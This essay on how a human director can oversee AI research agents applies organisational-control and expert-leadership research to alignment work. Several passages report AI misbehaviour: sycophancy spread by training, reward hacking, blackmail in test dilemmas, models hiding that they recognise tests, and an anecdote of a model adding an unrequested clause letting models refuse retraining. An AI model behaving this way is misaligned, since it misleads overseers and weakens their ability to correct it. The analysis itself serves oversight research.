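No developer sets out to reward deference or an interest in graders. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how such traits can spread anyway, using an equation that biologists apply to natural selection. Let s measure how strongly an output shows a trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training update changes that output's probability. If the trait is visible in the output itself, its average level T changes by

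ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when an update raises the probability of outputs that show the trait relative to other outputs. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers defer to the user, and an update makes those answers one and a half times as likely because they happened to be right more often. Deferential answers now make up 30 per cent, although the score depended only on being right. A trait that never appears in the model's outputs cannot spread this way, however useful it would be.

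Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with half a billion parameters. They gave it four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions, along with a suggestion from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then tested the model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one in the test.

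Prendergast's worker agrees with the manager because she rewards agreement. These models had an accurate answer key and still became yes men, because a suggestion that is right half the time is more accurate than a random choice among four options. The same could happen in alignment research if AI research agents trained mostly on problems where the director's initial guess was good. They might learn to follow her guesses and keep following them on harder problems, where she is more often wrong. The experiment used a very small model and simple sums, so it shows the mechanism but not how strong the effect would be in a current research agent.

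Reward-seeking may spread because it is useful in many settings. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

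A simplified example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model has a separate trick for each training environment and a general habit of working out what the grader will reward, and the habit starts out a thousand times rarer than each trick. Each of 100 updates multiplies the odds of whatever succeeded by 1.1. With only one environment, its trick and the habit benefit equally, so the habit remains a thousand times rarer. With ten environments, each trick benefits from ten updates and the habit from all 100, so the habit gains on each trick by a factor of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, and overtakes them all. *Physics of RL*, using its own toy model, similarly finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it is very rare at the start.

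Developers usually vary training so that a model learns the intended skill instead of a trick that works in one place. Variety helps with this, but it does not remove a strategy that works wherever there is a grader. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants gets the same high scores as one that wants to do the job well, so training on scores alone cannot select for one over the other.

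Researchers disagree about how far reward hacking leads to worse behaviour. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after training that taught it to cheat. On one question of programming style, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned a wide range of ways to cheat and a mild inclination to use them, but showed almost no other misbehaviour. That is better than a model becoming hostile in general, but a director who relies on its research reports would still have a serious problem.

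Training can also make good behaviour generalise. OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction to a model's ordinary training. The model improved on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception, and some of the benefit appeared even when the training examples came from a single subject. This is encouraging for a director who can recognise honesty in health or education but cannot judge it in alignment research. To rule out a reward-seeking model, though, she would also need evidence of how the model behaves when the grader appears to reward something else, or when there appears to be no grader.

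## Control by results, by procedure or by shared values

When nobody can measure the most valuable part of a job, rewarding the measurable part may do harm. A director can instead check that a researcher followed a sound procedure, or rely on the researcher to share the director's aims. William Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) explains which kinds of work allow each method.

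Ouchi had spent two years with the parts division of a large company, where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year and about 1,400 people stored and shipped them. The buyers asked three or four manufacturers for quotes and let competition set a fair price. The warehouse foremen had no prices to go by, so they watched people work and compared what they saw with written rules. The foremen's own work was harder to supervise, but their manager could avoid much of that supervision by promoting only workers committed to the company's objectives. Ouchi calls a group controlled through shared values a clan.

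Two questions decide which kind of control is possible.

| Can the manager measure results? | Does the manager know how the work produces them? | Means of control | Ouchi's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Results or procedure | Apollo moon programme |
| Yes | No | Results | Fashion boutique |
| No | Yes | Procedure | Tin can factory |
| No | No | Selection and shared values | Corporate research laboratory |

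In the factory, if the workers and machines go through the right steps, the manager knows without inspecting the cans that they are being made properly. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the boutique's owner can see each buyer's sales and how far the leftover dresses had to be marked down. Although the Apollo managers could have judged their staff by whether the astronauts came back, they had hundreds of controllers monitor every step because a single failure would have done too much harm.

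The head of a research laboratory cannot write rules that lead to discoveries. A discovery's value may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to show, so rewarding early results could encourage the wrong scientists. According to Ouchi, the laboratory therefore hires a select few people who have already absorbed the right values. It then keeps up the profession's ceremonies, such as tough seminars for newcomers, conferences and journal articles, which reward people for displaying those values. Ouchi suggests that a manager has little alternative, though outsiders may think these ceremonies useless. The method is demanding because people can tolerate great uncertainty about performance only if their aims hardly differ or, in the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, if congruence is close to 1.

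### Wilson's four kinds of agency

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson similarly sorted public agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe what the work achieves. Managers can observe both in a production agency such as a state pension office, where they can watch clerks process claims and check that the right payments go out. An army in peacetime is a procedural agency, because officers can watch soldiers drill but cannot tell how well they would fight. In war it becomes a craft agency, because commanders see little of what each soldier does but soon learn who won the battle. A school is a coping agency, because the head sees few lessons and cannot easily tell how much pupils learned from their teachers and how much they learned at home.

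Where outcomes are unclear, superiors tend to judge people by procedure. *Wilson on bureaucracy belated review* (2013) quotes Wilson's observation that police chiefs rarely lose their jobs because crime has risen, but can easily lose them if an officer beats a prisoner or the department fails to answer a call. The head of an AI safety team could face similar incentives. Colleagues would notice a missing signature at once, but might not notice for years that she had underestimated a model's risk. She would then have a reason to focus on whether AI research agents follow the rules, even where the rules have little to do with whether the research is right.

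Wilson asks whether managers can see the work, while Ouchi asks whether they understand how it produces results. For AI research agents, the answers can differ. A developer can record every command an agent runs, far more than a head teacher sees of any lesson. But a complete record of how an agent chose a benchmark does not show the director whether the choice was good. The record may also cover less of the work in future. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

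### Five alignment tasks

Control by results suits the task of raising a safety benchmark score, because the director can measure the score but usually doesn't know which training method will improve it. Chen and colleagues found that giving their AI research agents experienced researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the agents' performance, so detailed instructions about method would probably have added little. The director can also test whether a method works beyond the benchmark the agents were trying to improve. In the study, the strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The director still has to watch for distortions from rewarding a score.

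Control by results also suits the search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, at least when the search succeeds. Anyone can rerun the prompt to check that it works. The forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends delegating work with easily verified scores even to AI systems that people don't trust. But a report of no jailbreaks is as hard to confirm as a report of no bugs. The director can then use control by procedure and require the agent to try every known type of attack, though this leaves out the types nobody has thought of.

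Designing a new measure is more like the work in Ouchi's research laboratory. No existing score shows whether a proposed test for deception is good, and no procedure reliably produces good tests. A director can try the test on models that researchers have trained to deceive, and reject it if it misses them. But a test that catches them may still miss a model that learned to deceive in some other way. To assess that risk, she depends on the designer's judgement and candour.

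Whether a result will hold for a stronger model becomes clear only later, like the value of a scientific discovery. Tests on larger models help, but a stronger model may differ in ways that matter more than size, for instance by recognising when people are testing it. The director can record an agent's forecasts and score them when the next model arrives. This gives her some control by results, although she may learn whether a forecast was right only after relying on it, and a model that hides its failures would make the scores unreliable.

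Combining the evidence into a verdict on whether a model is safe is the hardest of the five tasks to control. Even if every mistake later comes to light, an assessor whose approvals are right 95 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of a perfect record over ten approvals, and one who is right only 80 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance. A mistake may also do serious harm before the company has approved ten models. Procedure can ensure that independent reviewers see the evidence and that somebody writes down their objections, but it cannot determine how much one worrying transcript should count against a thousand reassuring ones. The company therefore has to rely mainly on selection and shared values for the task where an error would probably do the most harm.

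### How scientists acquire their norms

Scientists arrive at a laboratory with norms that other people spent years instilling. A doctoral student works beside a supervisor, sees which shortcuts colleagues despise and defends her results to people who know where to look for mistakes. Later, her chances of a job, a grant or a prize depend heavily on the esteem of her peers, who can judge much of the work that her manager cannot. She also has reason to be careful because a rival who fails to reproduce her finding can damage her reputation. Ouchi notes that in hospitals, the certificates of doctors and nurses are evidence of their integrity as well as their skills.

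These norms let a manager leave scientists alone. Ouchi also argues that judging people by their values lets an organisation tolerate very different ways of working, which encourages experiment when nobody knows the best method. But clans monitor their members slowly and loosely, so they can drift far off course before anyone corrects them.

Psychology seems to have drifted in this way. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies. Statistically significant results had been reported in 97 per cent of the originals, but were found in only 36 per cent of the repeats. Some of the original findings may still have been right, and few of the scientists had committed fraud. Many had learned from respected colleagues that small samples and flexible analysis were acceptable. Professional norms had not protected the field from a mistake that most of its members shared, and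 other scientists took decades to measure the damage.

### Training a model's character

The nearest equivalent for an AI research agent is character training, in which a developer tries to give a model stable values instead of a list of permitted actions. Anthropic uses a constitution for this, which explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). It applies to Claude models on general release, but according to *Claude's Constitution*, some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A director should therefore ask whether it covers the model doing her research.

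In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training change how a model behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. They tested models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In the blackmail case, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests on average. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples.

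| Further training | Size of training set | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Showing the model thousands of examples of the right action helped only a little, but adding the reasons helped far more. The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though a person faced the dilemma in them and the model only had to discuss it. The quality of the examples also mattered. The rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better.

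Training on dilemmas resembling the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on a separate automated audit, so a director who looked only at the test would have thought the model safer than it was. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training was meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment does not show that the values would survive long training for results. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where its training encourages it.

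Other results also suggested that the models had not fully adopted the values as their own. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers depending on whether researchers asked what Claude believed or asked "what do you think". Ouchi distinguishes between employees who believe in an organisation's aims and employees who follow them because they identify with a respected boss or group. A model that behaves well mainly while playing Claude may be more like the second kind of employee, although nobody knows whether the model's internal workings support the comparison.

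### Relying on values that nobody can fully check

Seven months later, Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, gave a less hopeful account. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training barely carried over to new situations, and they got their best results by trying many sets of examples on older, mostly smaller models. Character training can therefore improve conduct in situations it never covered, but a developer cannot assume that a particular set of examples has done so. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. In Ouchi's terms, instilling values in a model is itself a job whose results are hard to measure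 and whose process people only partly understand. A laboratory director can rely on a profession that has trained scientists for generations, but an AI company has to instill values itself and then judge whether it succeeded.

A model can also pass tests of character more easily if it recognises them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but it had realised when it was being tested, as Neel Nanda explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into ordinary language and found cases where it believed it was being tested but did not say so.

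It can also be dangerous for a model to mistake a real environment for a simulation. In the four break-ins that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, the evaluators had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and good values gave little protection once a model had misjudged its situation.

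Replacing models adds to the difficulty. Clans need stable membership because people absorb values slowly, but AI companies release new models every few months. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) notes that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training. Copies of one model start with the same values, which no human organisation can arrange, but a director has to find out again what those values are whenever she changes models.

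She also needs to test the values that matter in research. A model that refuses to blackmail an engineer may still do poor work on a project it dislikes. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, gives a possible example that he calls highly anecdotal. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help write training documents that would make a model accept correction by people even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause allowing a model to refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. When questioned, Claude acknowledged that Lundqvist had not asked for the clause and said it had no record of why it had added it. The addition may have been an innocent mistake. Lundqvist became suspicious because he could measure the experiment's result, and the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents he used. If Claude had added a similar exception to a written argument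 that a model was safe, he would have had no failed measurement to prompt him to look for it.

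## Whether managers who know the work get better results

If a client's ignorance is the main obstacle to delegating research, as Wentworth argues, managers who know the work should get better results. Researchers have tested this on basketball coaches, university heads, hospital chief executives and ordinary supervisors. Amanda Goodall, a management scholar, calls a manager who first excelled at the work an expert leader. She wrote or co-wrote most of the favourable studies described here, and other researchers produced the contrary evidence.

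### Basketball coaches who had been star players

Sport is a convenient place to start because results are easy to measure. In *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) studied 68 head coaches in the National Basketball Association over seven seasons. Sixteen had played in the league's annual all-star game, which features its best players, and their teams won 53.3 per cent of their games. Teams won 48.8 per cent under the 26 coaches who had played in the league without becoming all-stars, and 44.5 per cent under the 26 who had never played in it.

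Rich teams might hire both famous coaches and better players, so Goodall and her colleagues controlled for each team's spending on players and, in some comparisons, for lasting differences between teams. Teams coached by former all-star players still had winning percentages 5.9 to 11.4 points higher, or about five to nine more wins in an 82-game season.

They also looked at what happened when teams changed coach.

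| New coach's playing career | Games won, season before | Games won, first season | Average, three seasons before | Average, first four seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never played in the league | 40.4% | 35.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| Played, never an all-star | 38.7% | 39.1% | 42.8% | 46.3% |
| All-star | 46.4% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 49.9% |

In their first season, the all-stars' teams had a winning percentage 14 points higher than teams whose new coach had never played. The gap had already been six points the season before, because the all-stars took over better teams. Over the longer period, winning percentages rose by 3.0 points under all-stars and 3.5 points under other former players, and fell by 2.2 points under coaches who had never played. Goodall and colleagues conclude that excellence as a player matters more than a long career, and most of their regressions support this. But the averages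 suggest that much of the benefit came from having played at that level at all. These averages are only a rough guide, since they include later seasons even when the coach had already left.

It is harder to establish whether playing experience caused the wins. Goodall and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect who gets the job but have no influence of their own on results. One was whether a coach was born in the team's state, since people may accept less money to work near home. With this method, the estimated effect of an all-star coach became larger. However, the instrument that best predicted a coach's playing record was his height, which they set at zero for anyone who had never played in the league. This variable mostly reflects whether he had played, so using it cannot rule out that some trait, such as determination, made the same men good players and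 good coaches. Goodall and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that the coaches who never became stars are also unusually driven, and that the benefit grows with the number of all-star seasons.

The all-stars had stopped playing at least 17 years earlier, on average, and their knowledge was apparently still useful. A director's experience of alignment research may no longer be useful after a few years, because the models and methods change much faster than basketball does.

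### Scholars in charge of universities and doctors in charge of hospitals

Universities are closer to research laboratories. In work that Goodall and colleagues summarise, Goodall found that better universities tend to have presidents with stronger research records. She also followed a group of British universities over time and found that those led by highly cited scholars performed best over the next decade. Because the performance was measured later, it is less likely that success simply attracted distinguished leaders. But a university that has decided to improve its research may appoint an eminent scholar as part of that plan, in which case it would have improved somewhat under any leader.

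Goodall's *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011) used a media ranking of the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialties and traced the careers of their 300 chief executives. Quality scores were about 25 per cent higher in hospitals run by doctors, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership, which adds that this does not prove that doctors make better leaders. The study compared hospitals at a single point in time, all already among the best. A hospital with an excellent reputation may find it easier to recruit a prominent doctor to run it.

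*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) addresses the more basic question of whether it matters who runs a hospital. It uses data on 469 chief executives of English public hospitals between 2000 and 2013, and concentrates on 95 who had run two hospitals for at least two years each. If some chief executives are better than others, then when a hospital does unusually well under one of them, the next hospital that person runs should also do unusually well.

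When chief executives moved between hospitals, their record at the first barely predicted clinical results, staff satisfaction or finances at the second. It weakly predicted measures such as waiting times, but the second hospital may have been heading in that direction before the new chief arrived. Differences in pay did carry over, so hospital boards apparently believed some chief executives were better than others, although the results did not show it.

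Janke and colleagues also found that a standard statistical test can mislead people who study leaders. The test detected differences between the chief executives, but it also detected differences every time when a computer assigned them to hospitals at random, 100 times. Hospitals have good and bad periods, and the test counted these as effects of whoever was nominally in charge.

The English results are weaker evidence about doctors than about chief executives in general, because only five of the 95 were doctors and another 20 were nurses or other health professionals. Chief executives also stayed in one job for less than four years on average, which may be too short to change an organisation with about 4,500 employees. Janke and colleagues did find that clinically trained chiefs had better clinical results in teaching hospitals, by 0.20 standard deviations relative to other hospitals. This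 fits Goodall's theory, but chiefs with private-sector experience had an advantage of almost the same size. These were two of 80 combinations the researchers tested. Seven were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, when about four would be expected by chance.

### The Chilean reform

Chile provides better evidence of cause, because a reform changed how public hospitals chose their chief executives. Before the reform, nearly all the chief executives were doctors. Muñoz and Otero (2024), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, report that doctors defended this custom by arguing that people without medical training would always know too little, compared with the medical staff, to make final decisions about running a hospital. This argument is much like Wentworth's.

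A law passed in 2003 replaced discretionary appointments of hospital chief executives with open competition. Hospitals adopted the new system at different times, so Muñoz and Otero could compare those that had adopted it with those that had not. Over the three years after adoption, deaths in hospital fell by about 7 per cent from an average of 2.5 per cent of patients, or nearly two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Patients in the public system could not choose their hospital, and deaths did not rise at neighbouring hospitals or at home, so the hospitals had probably not just turned away the sickest people. Replacing a chief executive without the reform had no effect.

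The reform raised the share of chief executives with management training by 40 percentage points. Fewer were doctors without such training, and more were people with management degrees or doctors who had also studied management. Most of the fall in deaths came from hospitals whose new chief had a management qualification. Muñoz and Otero warn that the training may not be the reason, since better managers may be more likely to study management. Open competition could also have selected more capable people, whatever they had studied.

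The doctors' argument did not hold up well. Medical knowledge was not enough to make them good chief executives, and some people without it did the job successfully. But a hospital chief leaves treatment decisions to doctors further down, who can judge one another's work. A basketball coach chooses the tactics and corrects the players himself, so he has more use for detailed knowledge of the game. Someone who picks the experiments for a few AI research agents and interprets the results is more like the coach. The head of an AI company, who has a research staff to do this, is more like the hospital chief, as long as the staff still understand the work.

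### How clinical managers respond to financial incentives

Managers who come from a profession may also have different goals than other managers. Glenn (2026), in *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care*, studied how American nonprofit hospitals reacted when the government began to penalise high readmission rates and reward quality. She mainly compared 62 hospitals that had a clinically trained executive throughout 2010 to 2014 with 389 that never had one. Both groups reduced readmissions, but the hospitals without clinical executives did so faster. The difference disappeared when she considered only whether the chief executive was clinically trained.

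A faster response to an incentive is not always an improvement in care, so this result does not necessarily count against expert leaders. Glenn cites an earlier study by Gupta, who attributed around 40 per cent of the fall in readmissions under the penalty programme to hospitals being selective about patients. Hospitals without clinical executives also responded much as for-profit hospitals did. Glenn concludes that clinicians give more weight to patients' welfare and that their expertise makes improvements easier for them to achieve. They may therefore already have been doing some of what the programme was meant to encourage, without a financial incentive. The first group of hospitals averaged 218 beds and the second 101, so the comparison is reliable only if they would otherwise have followed similar trends.

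The wider research on hospitals is similarly divided. *Does (professional) leadership matter for staff satisfaction?* (Veronesi, Jacobsen and Altanlar, 2025) reviews studies that link leadership by doctors with better care and lower mortality, and leadership by general managers with better operations and finances. It also cites a 2022 meta-regression by Netra, Sørensen and Nejstgaard, which statistically combined the results of earlier studies and confirmed that the evidence is mixed.

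### What employees think of bosses who know the job

*Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) used a survey in which about 1,600 British workers answered the question "Could your supervisor do your job if you were away?" on a four-point scale and rated their job satisfaction on a seven-point scale. Those who said it was very true that their boss could do their job were about 0.4 points more satisfied than those who said it was not true at all. That difference was almost double the combined effect of being married and working in the public sector.

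The same survey asked whether supervisors knew their own job well, and the gap between the top and bottom answers was about 0.9 points. When Artz and colleagues considered both questions together, the effect of a supervisor being able to do the worker's job fell by more than half, while the effect of supervisors knowing their own job hardly changed. Employees apparently care more about whether the boss is good at managing than whether the boss could do their job. A director who could not do what her AI research agents do might still be good at setting goals, dividing up work and deciding what to believe.

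The same workers rated their supervisor's competence and their own job satisfaction, so a worker who is fed up may mark down both. Artz and colleagues tried to deal with this by using American surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly. In about 27,000 responses, each step up a four-point scale of supervisor competence went with 0.30 points more satisfaction, also on a four-point scale. The figure fell to about 0.23 when they looked only at changes in each person's answers over time, and to 0.12 among people who had stayed in the same job at the same workplace. A link remained, but much of the original figure seems to have reflected differences between people and between jobs. Even the lowest estimate could be too high if a worker's opinion of the boss changed because something else at work had gone wrong.

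In *How clinical expertise drives job satisfaction in Danish hospitals*, Bäker, Goodall and colleagues avoided part of this problem by surveying managers and staff separately. They measured the expertise of 184 clinical directors by their experience, education and recognition from peers, and asked 803 doctors under them about job satisfaction and plans to stay. More expert directors had better personnel practices, and their doctors were more satisfied as a result. The effect through personnel practices was very small. Its coefficient was 0.03, which would usually mean that doctors whose director was one standard deviation more expert were 0.03 standard deviations more satisfied. A single survey cannot show whether the expert director or the good management came first, since a well-run department may also attract a distinguished director.

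Veronesi and colleagues followed 148 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, over eight years and compared staff satisfaction with the share of doctors on the board. A larger share of doctors had no detectable effect on its own. It was associated with higher satisfaction only when the doctors had spent more than about ten years in management roles, or when the board's members had served together for longer than usual. The doctors averaged just under eight years in management, so the typical doctor fell short of this. In some additional analyses, having doctors with little or no managerial experience on the board was associated with lower satisfaction.

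In both the English and Chilean studies, professional expertise was more useful to people who had also learned to manage. An AI company that promotes its best alignment researcher to direct many AI research agents may therefore be disappointed at first. There is some evidence that leadership can be taught. In a field experiment that Goodall and colleagues describe, soldiers did better at physical fitness and weapons use when their officers had been trained to develop their followers.

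### How knowledge of the work might help

The most obvious explanation is that managers who know the work have better judgement. A former player may notice things in a game that other coaches miss, and a doctor may know which changes on a ward will prevent readmissions. Glenn tested this by comparing executives from medical specialties that deal more or less closely with the conditions in the payment programmes, and concluded that expertise probably explained part of the difference between hospitals. This explanation matters most for AI research, because a director who can tell a good experiment from a bad one can do so whoever runs it.

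Experts may also be better teachers. Goodall and colleagues cite a study of Pat Summitt, one of the most successful coaches in American college basketball. Observers recorded 3,296 of her actions, and nearly half were instruction. Teaching may be less useful with AI research agents, at least on tasks with a clear score. On such tasks, Chen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from experienced researchers' ideas.

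Managers who know the work may also get better results because they have more credibility with the people they manage. Players in the American league earned an average of $4 million to $5 million a year, and Goodall and colleagues suggest that it may take a former star to get their attention. If this were the main explanation, a manager's reputation for expertise should matter at least as much as the expertise itself. But in the Danish hospitals, Bäker and colleagues found weaker relationships for the expertise that others perceived than for the expertise shown by a director's record. An AI research agent may defer to a director whether or not she has earned it, and a director who wants honest results would often prefer less deference.

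Expert leaders might instead get better results by recruiting better people. If so, the all-star basketball coaches' advantage should have shrunk when the researchers compared teams that spent the same on players. It stayed about the same, so recruitment was probably not the main reason, although a famous coach might persuade good players to accept lower pay. Directors of AI research agents also choose whom to employ, but they have only a few models to choose from, and being famous doesn't help them recruit one.

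Finally, managers who know the work may create better conditions for doing it. A summary of Goodall's research for REF 2021, a national assessment of research at British universities, suggests that experts share the values and beliefs of the people they manage, and that this guides how they manage. The Danish results support this explanation, though the effect was small. In the American surveys, workers with competent supervisors were also more likely to say that they had the chance to do what they do best. Part of this could carry over to AI, since a director who understands the work can better decide which tasks a model should do. Shared values are harder to transfer, because a director can learn alignment research thoroughly without making her AI research agents want what she wants. In a hospital, doctors get their knowledge and their priorities from the same training, so these studies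 cannot easily separate the two.

### Applying the findings to AI research

The studies by Artz, Bäker and Veronesi and their colleagues all measured job satisfaction. Job satisfaction matters for human employees because unhappy people leave, and those who stay may work less well. An AI research agent cannot resign, and it is unclear what its job satisfaction would consist of or how a director could measure it. A model might do worse work on a project that conflicts with its values, but a survey of doctors or office workers cannot show how often that happens or whether a more knowledgeable director would prevent it. The studies of games won and patients who died are more relevant, but their findings also differ most on how much the person in charge matters.

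A second limit is that these studies mostly compare managers who know a great deal about the work with managers who know somewhat less. The basketball coaches who had never played in the league could still follow every game, and many had years of experience coaching college teams or assisting other coaches. Most English hospital chiefs had joined the health service early in their careers, and a chief without medical training can read a death rate as well as a doctor can. A director who could not follow her AI research agents' reasoning would be well outside that range. Her ignorance might worsen her results by a few percentage points, as it seems to have done for some of the coaches, or it might leave her unable to tell whether the research was succeeding.

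## How non-scientists directed large scientific projects

The directors of some famous scientific projects came closer to that position than most hospital chiefs do. A general, a secret police chief and a lawyer directed physicists and engineers whose calculations they could not have done. Each was a lay director, meaning someone who runs a scientific project but is not a scientist in its field. Lay directors oversaw the American and Soviet atomic bombs, the Polaris missile and the first Moon landing. They also paid for a fusion reactor that never worked, and backed a theory of heredity that held back Soviet biology for a generation.

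### Groves and the atomic bomb

Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had supervised the building of the Pentagon, took over the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, in September 1942. He chose J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist, to run the laboratory that would design the bomb. Oppenheimer had never managed a large organisation and, unlike the heads of the project's other main laboratories, had no Nobel Prize. Few senior scientists were enthusiastic about the choice, and security officers distrusted his left-wing connections. Groves asked the committee above him to suggest someone better, and when it had not done so after some weeks, Oppenheimer got the job.

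Groves could not check the physicists' calculations, but he could ask how accurate they were. *Groves on Making the Bomb* describes a meeting in Chicago on 5 October 1942, where about 15 leading scientists worked out how much plutonium or uranium a bomb would need. Groves asked how accurate the figure was, expecting to hear 25 or 50 per cent, but they said it was correct within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the true amount could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. He compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests. He pressed them and concluded that nobody could do better at the time. He needed no physics to ask the question, and he learned from the answer that he could not yet decide how big to build his factories.

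Groves also had his own scientific advisers. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, and Richard Tolman, a physical chemist from the California Institute of Technology, helped him interpret what the laboratories told him, and neither ran one of the laboratories competing for money. But they could not remove the uncertainty. When Groves asked late in 1942 whether the main method of making plutonium would work, one expert was 99 per cent confident and another gave it a 1 per cent chance, according to Bayesian Investor's *The Manhattan Project* (2022).

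Groves responded to such disagreements by trying several routes at once. A bomb could use plutonium, which had to be made in a reactor, or uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes a letter that Conant wrote in the spring of 1942, when five methods looked equally promising. Conant warned that anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

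In November 1942 a committee of engineers led by Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, toured the laboratories and compared the methods. It favoured gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through fine barriers, and recommended only a small plant for electromagnetic separation. Groves and his superiors built a large electromagnetic plant anyway, and it later did the last stage of enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb. The committee was independent and competent, but following its advice exactly would probably have delayed that bomb.

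If a director pursues several routes in parallel and each independently has a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64 per cent with two routes, 78 per cent with three and 92 per cent with five. The fourth and fifth add much less than the second, which fits the finding of RAND Corporation economists, cited by Lenfle, that the benefit falls off quickly after three or four. But the director has a 92 per cent chance of success only if a test reveals which route has worked. If she has to pick one of the five blindly, her chance is still 40 per cent. Extra routes cost a director of AI research agents far less than they cost Groves, but copies of one model may all follow much the same route.

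The parallel routes proved useful in 1944. Los Alamos, Oppenheimer's laboratory, had put most of its effort into a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In April it received its first reactor-made plutonium, which underwent spontaneous fission five times as often as earlier samples. In a gun, this would start the chain reaction too soon and the bomb would fizzle. By July the scientists knew that the plutonium gun would not work, and the uranium plants were far behind schedule. A small group had been studying a backup called implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium inwards. Oppenheimer reorganised the whole laboratory around it in two weeks.

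Groves also stopped treating the uranium enrichment methods as rivals. At Oppenheimer's suggestion, he added thermal diffusion, which the project had earlier discarded, and gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant. By the spring of 1945, the uranium was passing through the methods in sequence, with each enriching it a little further. Lenfle argues that most people who write about parallel teams overlook this option because they assume a director can only choose between methods, not combine them.

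### Beria and the Soviet bomb

In August 1945, soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of building a Soviet atomic bomb. Unlike Groves, Beria could compare what his physicists told him with what the Americans had already found, because spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had supplied documents on the American project.

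Beria couldn't interpret the American documents himself, so he relied on Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, who evaluated them with the help of specialists in fields such as metallurgy. According to the Nuclear Museum, Beria was especially suspicious of Kurchatov. The documents were more useful for checking the work of the many scientists who had never seen them, because their results could agree with the American ones only if both were right or both had made the same mistake.

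A PBS account describes how little Beria could learn without such help. A few days after the first Soviet reactor started up, he came to see it running. When the needle of the measuring instrument went off the scale, he asked, "Is that all?" He wanted to go closer, and became more suspicious when Kurchatov said it was too dangerous. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin about Beria's ignorance and, The Independent reports, lost his place in the programme.

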